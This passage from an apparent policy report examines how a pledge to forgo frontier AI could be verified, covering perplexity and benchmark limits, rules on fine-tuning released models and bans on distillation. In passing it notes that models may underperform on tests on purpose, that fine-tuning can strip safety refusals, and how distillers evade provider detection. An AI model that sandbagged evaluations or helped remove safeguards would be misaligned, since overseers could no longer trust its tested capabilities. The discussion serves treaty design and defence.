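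A limit tied to human ability would change less than one tied to the frontier, since people improve slowly. It would also be much too high for a state that is giving up frontier AI. OpenAI wrote this limit for companies that intend to keep developing AI, and says it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

OpenAI's suggested measure is more relevant to a pledge than its limits are. It recommends perplexity, alongside other tests, and calls it "our closest approximation of model IQ". To measure perplexity, testers show a model some text that it hasn't seen before. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the testers record the probability it gave to the token that really came next. They then calculate:

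log-perplexity = the average of −log(probability given to the actual next token)

A model that gave every actual next token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers also call log-perplexity "loss", and they usually measure it after pre-training.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, had argued for this measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and published the company's own results. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. A pledge could therefore forbid a state to train any model that predicts text better than GPT-4 did.

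Perplexity reflects improvements in training methods, which a FLOP count misses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter from METR who prefers it to compute alone for this reason. Perplexity also doesn't depend on anyone's skill at writing exam questions. But Pachocki concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies, and Faisal notes that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal software. A treaty body would need its own secret collection of text and each model as it stood at the end of pre-training, since later training changes how a model predicts ordinary text. The state would have to keep that version and hand over the right one.

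Anthropic's chief scientist replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomes the measure for research but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. First, it does not account for reinforcement learning. Second, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan thinks developers could cheat at almost no cost by changing their training so that the number gets worse while the model stays just as strong. Third, a limit on loss alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

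### Predicting a breach before training

A limit is much more useful if inspectors can apply it to a plan, as they can with a compute limit. A limit on what a model can do is hard to apply this way because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities.

Loss is the partial exception, because it falls fairly smoothly as developers add compute. Kaplan says loss helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. A state could therefore tell inspectors roughly what loss it expected from a planned run, and they could object before the run began.

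Loss no longer predicts capability once post-training starts. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability, according to Kaplan's figures as reported by 凤凰网科技. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, which would predict a higher score, but it scores 137 and o3 scores 149. A limit set between their two losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

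Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that the capability of open-weight reasoning models at a given perplexity rises 52 per cent as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If that frontier gained ten points on the Epoch index in a year, a state held to a fixed perplexity could still gain about five. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' private models. It also comes from a period when nobody was trying to get around a perplexity limit, and developers who tried might make faster progress in post-training.

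Inspectors may discover a breach only after the model exists. They could reduce the delay by testing saved versions of the model during training and stopping the run when one got close to the limit. That is practical at a declared site with cooperative staff. If they find the breach only after training, they can order the state to delete the weights, but they can't be sure they have found every copy.

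### What a score depends on

A finished model's test score can depend heavily on how the test is run. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that the foundation behind ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract puzzles, recorded a score for Astra of 62.7 per cent with its standard harness and 99.9 per cent with an adapter for OpenAI's system. The difference came from the harness, which is the software that presents the puzzles to the model and passes back its answers. Under a limit of 80 per cent, Astra would have been legal when tested with the standard harness and illegal when tested with the adapter.

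A treaty could count the best score that anyone achieves with a model. That is the safer rule, because a state would use the best software it had. But a model that passed inspection could become illegal a year later, with no change to its weights, because somebody wrote a better harness. The treaty would have to specify whether the state had broken its promise and what it should do about the model.

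A model, or a state that owns one, may also underperform on purpose, and testers have no sure way to detect this.

Indexes that combine many tests are steadier than single tests, but they also rank models differently. Epoch AI puts Astra two points ahead of Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts Astra five points behind, on a different index and scale. Epoch's ranking also changes with the subject. Lee gives Astra a record 170 for mathematics, but in software engineering Astra gets 164 and Fable 5.1 gets 167. A state in a dispute would cite whichever index suited it, so the pledge has to name one.

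Disagreements of a few points wouldn't matter much if the limit were far below the frontier, as it should be for this kind of pledge. But a swing of 37 percentage points on a single test would matter, and it is a good reason to use a broad index and to specify in an annex how models are tested, including the harness and the time allowed.

### Tests wear out

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When it appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6 per cent. Epoch AI had revised the problems in between, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the revisions can explain at most a small part of the rise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports that the model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability.

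Researchers call a test saturated when the best models score close to the maximum. A saturated test cannot measure how far apart those models are, since a model that scores 98 per cent might be slightly or vastly weaker than another with the same score. This is a serious problem for a limit defined by distance from the frontier.

A fixed limit can also make a state give up far more than its negotiators expected. Suppose a state had promised in July 2025 never to build a model that solved more than 20 per cent of Tier 4. No existing model came near that score, so the promise would have seemed a small concession. Fourteen months later, the leading model scored almost five times that limit. The other parties might be pleased that the state had given up so much, but its own companies would soon ask it to renegotiate or withdraw.

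Inspectors don't need to discard a saturated test, because it can still show that a weaker model scores below 20 per cent. But an old test's questions can end up in training data. A modest model can then score well from memory, and a state that has kept its pledge may be falsely accused of breaking it.

Newer tests avoid some of these problems. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget, in a form that the proof-checking language Lean can check. No developer could have trained a model on the answers, and the budget removes one source of dispute.

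But such a test measures the leading models. Most models that a pledging state could legally build would probably solve none of the 68, so the test wouldn't distinguish a harmless model from one just short of the frontier. Inspectors need fresh questions at a level that the leading companies' models passed years ago, and those companies have little reason to pay for them, so the treaty body would have to commission its own. An index can outlast any one test if its managers add harder tests and keep the scale the same. The Epoch index works this way, but few governments would let a private research group in another country decide each year what they had promised.

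### Models that inspectors never see

All of this testing requires access to the model. Anyone can test a model that a company sells to the public, and Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis routinely do, but a defence ministry can keep its model on its own servers and tell nobody. Satellites can find a large hall of chips, but no instrument outside the building can measure how capable a model is. Outsiders could compare Anthropic's three secret models with its public ones only because Kaplan chose to publish a chart, even though Anthropic sells its AI all over the world.

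A capability limit can't replace the search for chips, because a state that hides a cluster of 1,000 H100s from inspectors also hides whatever it trains there. Tests become useful once inspectors have found the site, when they can use the results to judge whether the model is a university experiment or something close to the frontier.

Even at a declared site, the two sides would have to agree on what access inspectors get to the model. Sending it questions and reading the answers reveals little about its weights, but thorough testers would also want to fine-tune it, to see what abilities a little further training brings out. That requires working with the weights, and the state may fear that a rival's inspectors will copy them. The state could keep the weights in its own data centre and let inspectors run their tests there. The inspectors could record a cryptographic fingerprint, a short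 code calculated from the weights that changes if anyone alters even one of them. On later visits, the fingerprint would show whether the state was still running the model they had tested, but only on the machines it let them see.

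## Bans on fine-tuning released frontier models

A state that is not allowed to train a large model can still download one that a foreign company has already paid to train, and continue training from the published weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that fine-tuning can also remove a model's built-in safeguards.

Whether a limit on training compute covers fine-tuning depends on the counting rule. Suppose the limit is 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. If each run counts separately, a state can start with DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, and legally add almost 10<sup>24</sup> more. If the compute used to train the starting model also counts, any fine-tuning of V3 would break the treaty, even a hospital adjusting it for an afternoon. Neither result is sensible, so a pledge needs a separate rule for modifying existing models.

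### Three ways to retrain a model

In full fine-tuning, the developer continues training the model on new data, and every weight can change. This again takes about six operations per active parameter per token. If a hospital group trains a model of V3's size on 100 million tokens of medical notes, it uses 6 × 37 billion × 100 million, or about 2.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. That is less than a hundred-thousandth of what DeepSeek used to train V3.

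Memory is the bigger obstacle. The chips have to hold the weights, a proposed correction to each weight and a record of past corrections, which commonly takes about 16 bytes per weight. For V3's 671 billion weights, that is more than ten terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the hospital group would need well over a hundred of them, even though the arithmetic would take only a few minutes.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a technique from 2021, avoids most of this. The developer freezes the original weights and trains a small number of extra ones. A model stores its weights in large grids of numbers called matrices. For a matrix W with d rows and k columns, the developer trains two thin matrices, B (d rows, r columns) and A (r rows, k columns), and then uses:

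W′ = W + BA

The rank r is a small number, such as 16. At that rank, if W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million weights, while A and B together contain about 262,000, or 0.4 per cent as many. The developer saves A and B in a file called an adapter, which users load alongside the original model. Apple uses adapters to run several specialised models on top of one shared model, as Willison notes in *14 items tagged “fine-tuning”*.

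LoRA saves much more memory than arithmetic. The chips still have to pass every token forwards and backwards through the frozen weights, so the arithmetic falls only from about six operations per parameter per token to about four. A compute limit therefore restricts LoRA almost as much as full fine-tuning, but a limit on the size of chip clusters restricts it less. The 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total. That is far too little for ordinary full fine-tuning of V3, but should be enough for LoRA, since V3's frozen weights take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each.

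Reinforcement learning can train either all of a model's weights or just an adapter. It requires problems whose answers a program can check, but not worked solutions. In *Composition-RL* (2026), researchers trained an open-weight model with four billion parameters on about 12,000 maths problems, then combined the problems into harder ones and continued training from the resulting weights. This second round raised the model's score by 9.7 points on a 2024 American school mathematics competition and by 5.2 points on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge of many subjects. A third round, with longer combinations, brought a further gain.

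### What Cursor built on a Chinese model

The American company Cursor, which makes a coding tool, went much further in 2026. It built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor continued the pre-training on mostly code, briefly fine-tuned the model on programming tasks, and then applied reinforcement learning.

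Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee, said that only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model went into the base (quoted in Digital Applied, 2026), so Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot. For Composer 2.5, released in May on the same base, Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's share at 85 per cent, nearly six times Moonshot's.

Moonshot trained K2, the predecessor of K2.5, with 32 billion active parameters on 15.5 trillion tokens, or about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. On that basis, Cursor added at least 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to make Composer 2, and about 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> to make Composer 2.5. These are rough minimums, because K2.5 had more training than K2.

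Composer 2.5 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on CursorBench, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. CursorBench is Cursor's own test of programming, so the result is weak evidence of the model's knowledge of law or medicine. But Cursor caught up with two leading developers in a commercially important skill without having trained the base model, probably with well under 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in total.

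Cursor announced in *Composer 2.5* that it had then begun training a much larger model from scratch, with ten times as much compute. A state's engineers could likewise learn most of what they need by retraining downloaded models, and would then be better prepared to train a frontier model if the state ever left the agreement.

Most fine-tuning achieves far less. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that fine-tuning improves a language model's general performance by about 2 per cent when it uses 14.4 per cent as much compute as the original training, though it can improve performance on narrow tasks much more. The paper's examples include models from 2021 and 2022, before developers used reinforcement learning on a scale close to Cursor's, so the estimate is probably too low for current methods.

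### A fixed limit on added compute

The draft by Scher and colleagues prohibits any post-training run above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, a tenth of its limit for other training. This limit is mainly meant for older models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and had published the weights of many of them. Since nobody can stop people from using those models, the limit applies only to large modifications. The draft treats any training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, so a company in Cursor's position could not escape the limit by calling its work "continued pre-training".

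The limit leaves ordinary users a lot of room. A developer could train a model of V3's size on 450 billion tokens before reaching 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, or on 45 billion before reaching 10<sup>22</sup>, the level at which the draft requires approval. The hospital group with 100 million tokens would stay far below both levels.

The limit fits less well with the rule on unmonitored chips. Scher and colleagues consider it somewhat impractical to reach the prohibited level on 16 undeclared H100s, because reaching 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would take two years. But the prohibited level for post-training is only 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. By their figures, the chips reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in 7.3 days when running in 8-bit precision at half their peak speed, so they would reach 10<sup>23</sup> in about 73 days. Lowering the chip threshold to eight H100s would only double that to about five months.

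A developer could also split the training into several runs, since the articles on training runs contain no rule for adding up their compute. Someone with 16 H100s could train a downloaded model for a week, stop just below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, and start another run from the new weights. After about ten and a half weeks, the model would have had more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of extra training without any single run needing approval. Inspectors might argue that the whole series was one run, but the text doesn't settle this. The rounds in *Composition-RL* show that dividing training this way is normal practice and need not put the developer at a disadvantage.

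A better rule would add up all the training a model has received since its publication, whoever did it. Aguirre's counting rule, in Keep the Future Human's *Compute accounting technical details*, would include earlier training runs. But it would also include the original pre-training, so a fine-tuning rule would have to start counting from the published weights. The total should include adapter training, because several teams can train adapters separately and then combine them in one model.

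Fixed limits can also be far too high. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a fine-tuned version of a large model as a new one only if the developer used at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and spent more than $10 million. The compute threshold is 300 times Scher and colleagues' limit, and on the rough figures above, Composer 2.5 would have stayed below it.

### A share of the original compute

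The EU uses a relative limit. A company that modifies another company's general-purpose model takes on a provider's legal duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. According to Freshfields, a company that doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it should use a threshold of a third of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for other general-purpose models.

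The European Commission set this threshold high so that most fine-tuning would stay below it. A company that exceeds it has to document only its own changes and data. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that in July 2025 the Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold. Eight months later, Composer 2 used about nine times the threshold of one third of its base model's compute.

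A relative limit works badly in a pledge because it allows more retraining of stronger models. With a limit of one third of the original training compute, a state could add 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to DeepSeek's V3, but 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to a published model that had taken 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Some frontier developers use about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train a whole model. Even an improvement as large as the one from V3 to R1 might not count as a significant modification, because DeepSeek used slightly under a third of V3's compute to make it.

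Small runs are a problem here too. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Commission doesn't specify whether successive modifications count together. If they don't, three runs that each use just under a third of the original compute would nearly double the compute behind a model without any of them passing the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that the United States count fine-tuning towards its thresholds once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original compute. This lower cutoff would still need a rule for adding up runs.

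### A licence for modifications that add capability

The plan *A Narrow Path* comes from people connected with the campaign group ControlAI. ControlAI proposes licences based on what a modification does. Under its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, anyone who builds an application on a licensed model would need an "application licence". The regulator would automatically approve applications that don't significantly upgrade the model's capabilities, and examine the rest for safety.

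This rule is closest to what the other parties care about, because a developer who gained a lot of capability from little compute would still need approval. But it applies only to modifications of licensed models, and a developer needs a training licence only above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. V3 is well below that level, so a state could retrain it without approval. A pledge would have to extend the rule to every downloaded model above some level of capability.

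The regulator would also have to decide what counts as a significant upgrade, usually before anyone has trained the modified model. *The regulation of fine-tuning* proposes a hybrid legal test for substantial modifications, in which compute is only one factor. Such a test could spare the regulator from examining thousands of trivial changes, but it would still need good ways to measure capability in the important cases.

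The table applies the three rules to modifications of very different sizes. For the licence, a pledge is assumed to cover all downloaded models.

| Modification | Added FLOP | Fixed limit of 10<sup>23</sup> | One-third rule | Capability licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 trained on 10 million tokens of virology | 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> | Allowed | Below the line | Depends on the tests |
| V3 trained on 100 million tokens of medical notes | 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> | Allowed | Below the line | Probably automatic approval |
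| V3 turned into R1 | About 10<sup>24</sup> | Forbidden | Close to the line | Examination |
| Kimi K2.5 turned into Composer 2 | At least 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Forbidden | Above the line | Examination |

The virology case is the hardest. Sixteen H100s could fine-tune the model on ten million tokens in a few minutes. That might not be enough data to make the model useful to someone building a weapon, but a fixed limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP would still allow a thousand times as much. Any compute limit low enough to prevent this would be too low for hospitals. A regulator could refuse a licence, but only if the developer applied for one and the regulator tested the model's knowledge of virology.

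If a model knows how to help with a cyberattack but refuses, a developer can remove that safeguard by training the model to comply, without teaching it anything new. The developer could then argue that the modification adds no capability and should be approved automatically. The text should therefore treat the removal of safeguards as a capability upgrade.

### Finding a modified model

Because the original file of an open-weight model is public, inspectors can compare its cryptographic fingerprint with that of the model on a state's servers. If the two differ, inspectors know that someone has modified the model or converted its format, but not how much compute went into the change. LoRA fine-tuning leaves the original file unchanged, so inspectors would also have to look for adapters.

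They also need to find the model. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that Cursor didn't disclose at first that Composer 2 was based on Kimi K2.5, and that this came out only after Moonshot's own staff investigated. Moonshot's staff could investigate because Cursor was selling access to the model, which a defence ministry would not do.

Tracking chips helps mainly against large modifications. A hundred H100s fit in a shipping container, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspectors to miss hidden sites of that size. Those chips could pass 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in 12 days, but they would need almost three years to add 9 × 10<sup>24</sup>, and Cursor added at least that much. At a declared site with 1,000 H100s, a run of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP would take 28 hours, or about 0.3 per cent of a year's computing. Inspectors could plausibly prevent another modification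 on the scale of Composer at such a site, but they would struggle to rule out a single run slightly over the limit.

### Who would lose from a ban

A ban on all fine-tuning would end these arguments about thresholds, but it would affect many people who have no interest in the frontier. Forrester's *The Market Is Finally Making Fine-Tuned Models Happen* describes companies that adapt open-weight models to their own data because the results are smaller, cheaper to run and better at the company's own tasks. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack, for *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, that many EU businesses don't develop their own general-purpose models. A hospital may also have to keep patient records on its own computers, so it can't send them to a foreign company's API. Inspectors couldn't enforce a total ban, because anyone can fine-tune a small model on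 a single chip.

A limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP on all training added since publication would still allow nearly all of this work. It would mainly hurt companies that want to do what Cursor did. The pledging state could ask for an exception for them, but the other parties would have good reason to refuse, because a model that programs as well as the leading ones is the sort of thing they wanted the state to give up.

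## Bans on distilling frontier models

A limit on fine-tuning somebody else's weights doesn't stop a state from training its own weights on a foreign model's answers. Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman, argues that rivals can stay six to twelve months behind the United States this way for 5 to 10 per cent of the spending, according to CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026). Harrigan was promoting a bill, so his figures may exaggerate how well this works. But a state that kept up that well would give up very little by pledging not to develop frontier AI.

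### From prompts to a student model

The developer collects prompts, such as maths problems or programming tasks, and sends them to the teacher. The teacher returns answers, sometimes with a reasoning trace, which is its step-by-step working. The developer then checks the answers by running the code, comparing results with known solutions or having another model grade them, and discards the bad ones. The developer trains the student on the remaining answers and their prompts.

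If the developer has only the text, training raises the probability that the student gives to each token the teacher wrote. If the developer also has the teacher's output probabilities, the student can learn from all the tokens the teacher considered. Training then reduces this quantity at each point in the text:

loss = −Σ (teacher's probability for token v) × log(student's probability for token v)

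The sum covers every token v in the vocabulary. Suppose the teacher gives "increases" a probability of 60 per cent, "rises" 30 per cent and "grows" 10 per cent. A student trained on text gets only the word the teacher sampled, while a student trained on probabilities learns that all three words fit and how likely each one is. Commercial APIs usually return text and at most a few of the top probabilities, but anyone with the teacher's weights can compute all of them.

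The extra information in a larger model's probabilities can save a lot of computing. Alibaba's 2025 "Qwen3 Technical Report" compares two ways of improving a student model with eight billion parameters. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 chip-hours and brought the student's score on a 2024 American school mathematics competition to 67.6 per cent, while training it to match a larger model's probabilities took 1,800 chip-hours and brought the score to 74.4 per cent.

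A teacher model can also help without writing any of the student's training text. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek had Anthropic's model Claude grade answers against a marking scheme to supply rewards for reinforcement learning. Other developers had Claude invent tasks for their models to practise on. A ban on "training on a model's answers" might miss both, so a pledge should also mention grades and tasks.

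### What a few thousand answers can do

In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. This produced 10,750 examples in two languages for training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). If the examples averaged 2,000 tokens, one training pass took about 9 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, which 16 H100s could do in 20 minutes.

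The 2025 paper *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, measures the gain more clearly. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 problems, using reasoning traces from a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or roughly 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. The model's score on the same mathematics competition rose from about 27 to 50 per cent.

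DeepSeek used more data, training another 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 examples it had prepared with R1. That model scored 72.6 per cent. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning, without a teacher, scored 47 per cent.

These student models were already strong before distillation. Alibaba had trained its 32-billion-parameter model on up to 18 trillion tokens, using about 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A thousand examples contain too little mathematics to teach such a model the subject, so they probably train it to make better use of what it had already learned. The results come from school mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and other skills may transfer less well. AsiaOne notes that developers who distil still need advanced computing power.

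### Counting the teacher's compute

Suppose a state accepts a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and trains its own model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The state then uses R1, which has 37 billion active parameters, to write 800,000 answers averaging 10,000 tokens each, and trains its model once on all of them.

| Work | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Pre-training the student | 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
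| Generating 8 billion tokens of answers | 5.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
| Training the student on them | 3.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
| **Total without the teacher's training** | **7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup>** |
| Training the teacher | 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| **Total with the teacher's training** | **4.7 × 10<sup>24</sup>** |

Distillation adds about 0.1 per cent to the student's training compute, so the state stays well within its limit. If the teacher's training compute counts too, the total is nearly five times the limit. With a frontier teacher trained using 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the total would be about 140 times the student's own training compute.

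In an advisory on Chinese AI companies, US security agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data DeepSeek got through distillation.

Neither existing rule for counting training compute handles distillation well. The European Commission's rule leaves out the compute used to train the teacher model, while Aguirre's adds all of it to the student's total, even if the student trained on only one of the teacher's answers.

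### The dispute between Washington and Beijing

The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), three US agencies responsible for intelligence, cybersecurity and law enforcement, published an advisory on 8 September accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They say the Chinese government was probably aware of this. The agencies accept that distillation is generally legitimate, but they describe these campaigns as malicious and as the core of the companies' strategy. They also say the companies got around regional restrictions through a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations".

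American developers had made similar accusations for months. In February, Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Google complained of a campaign with more than 100,000 requests, and OpenAI accused DeepSeek in a memo to Congress, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Ofonagoro's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of taking another 28 million responses. Anthropic has the usage records, but nobody else can check them, and it has an interest in its accusations being believed because it competes with these companies and supports US chip export controls.

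The advisory's dates for DeepSeek's distillation don't match the models' release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after V3 and R1 first appeared in December 2024 and January 2025. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the list doesn't make that clear. A state making an accusation under a treaty would need to be more careful.

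In July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique when US Commerce Department officials raised the matter at talks in Chengdu. A US official cited in the Reuters investigation, which AsiaOne carried, said the Chinese side was open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused China of stealing on an industrial scale, but he thinks distilled models fall short of the originals' full capabilities (the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale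 espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) summarises his memorandum).

The volume of distilled data alone can't show how much distillation helped. If DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, they came to 300 million tokens, or 0.002 per cent of V3's pre-training data. But *s1* reports a large gain from far less, and the campaigns that Anthropic describes concentrated on reasoning, programming and software tool use, which developers mostly teach in post-training. Distillation therefore probably explains more of the progress in those skills than in general knowledge. Measuring its contribution would require training the same models again without the answers from American models.

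The other parties to a pledge would worry about even partial gains from distillation. Reuters found in more than 80 papers and patents that Chinese military researchers have used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026).

### How American bills define distillation

US law doesn't forbid distillation as such. The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in April, gives the fullest definition of a "model extraction attack", which is the unauthorised extraction of a closed-source model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The queries must also get around access controls, use false credentials, or break terms of service that prohibit training on the outputs. Officials may infer the purpose from the volume, pattern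 and timing of the queries, or from their concentration on particular skills.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill with amendments by 43 votes to 0, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, supports the bill but finds its definition of an attack too broad because it relies so heavily on companies' terms of service. A company could change what counts as an attack by rewriting its terms.

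A second bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act of October, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary standards against distillation attacks, but it leaves the term undefined. CyberScoop points out that NIST would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing of open-weight models.

These bills protect American companies from theft. A non-development pledge has a different purpose, and the April definition of an "extraction attack" would leave large gaps in it. The definition covers only closed models with American owners, and it exempts any training that the owner allows. A state could still buy an American company's permission to distil its model, or distil a Chinese open-weight model.

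### Four possible clauses

The simplest clause would forbid a state to train models on the outputs of any model on an agreed list. The parties could list every model above a certain score on a capability index, whether or not its weights are public. The ban would be clear, but it would also cover a hospital that used a few thousand chatbot answers to train a small model for sorting appointments. It would also need a rule for indirect distillation, since a state could train on the outputs of an unlisted model that had been trained on those of a listed one.

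A clause that requires the owner's consent would exempt the hospital if the AI company agreed. But it would let a private company release a state from a promise the state made to other states. The owner of an open-weight model may also have already given everyone permission, as DeepSeek did when it released R1 under a licence that expressly allows distillation. The clause should require the treaty body's consent instead.

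A cap on volume would still allow small projects. A limit of 100,000 answers per student would allow the hospital's model and the *s1* experiment, which used 1,000 examples, but forbid training on R1's 800,000. The cap has to count every answer the state requests, because a state could otherwise ask for ten million and keep the best 100,000. It also has to apply to the state's combined total for each family of models. Otherwise, several laboratories could each distil a different skill and later train a single student on all of them.

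The last option is to add a share of the teacher's training compute to the student's. If a frontier teacher used 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a share of 1 per cent would use up the whole limit of 10<sup>24</sup>. A share of 0.1 per cent would add 10<sup>23</sup>, and the student in the example above would remain legal. The parties could instead make the share proportional to the fraction of the student's training data that came from the teacher. That fraction was about 0.05 per cent in the example, even though the teacher's answers might have produced most of the student's skill in reasoning. No share accurately reflects how much the student gains from the teacher, and developers often keep their models' training compute secret.

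The table applies the clauses to three cases under a compute limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The last column counts the teacher's compute in full.

| Case | Ban on listed models | Owner's consent | Cap of 100,000 answers | Teacher's compute added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital uses 5,000 frontier answers, with the company's permission | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Laboratory takes 13 million answers through false accounts | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
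| Laboratory has R1 write 800,000 answers on its own chips | Forbidden if R1 is listed | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |

A ban on distilling listed models, with an exemption for small volumes, fits these cases best. A state could still gain a good deal from a few thousand well-chosen reasoning traces, but lowering the exemption limit would mostly hurt hospitals and universities.

### What the provider's records can show

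A company that sells API access can see what each customer asks its models. Anthropic looks for large numbers of similar prompts aimed at one narrow skill, and for accounts that share payment methods or act at the same time. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. It also detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, which is about as early as an inspector could expect to detect one.

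The distillers adapt, though. Anthropic found that one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary customers' traffic. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by about 90 to 99 per cent. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) puts false positives from the detection software at under 0.1 per cent. The reported reduction is encouraging but hard to verify, because a provider can count only the distillation it recognises. Even a 99 per cent cut would leave 130,000 exchanges from a campaign of 13 million.

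Because most customers are honest, even a low false-positive rate can mean that most flagged requests are innocent. If 100 requests in a million come from distillers, software that catches all of them with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent will also flag about 1,000 honest requests, so only about one flagged request in eleven will come from a distiller. A flag is therefore a reason to review an account's whole history, but it is far from enough evidence to accuse a state.

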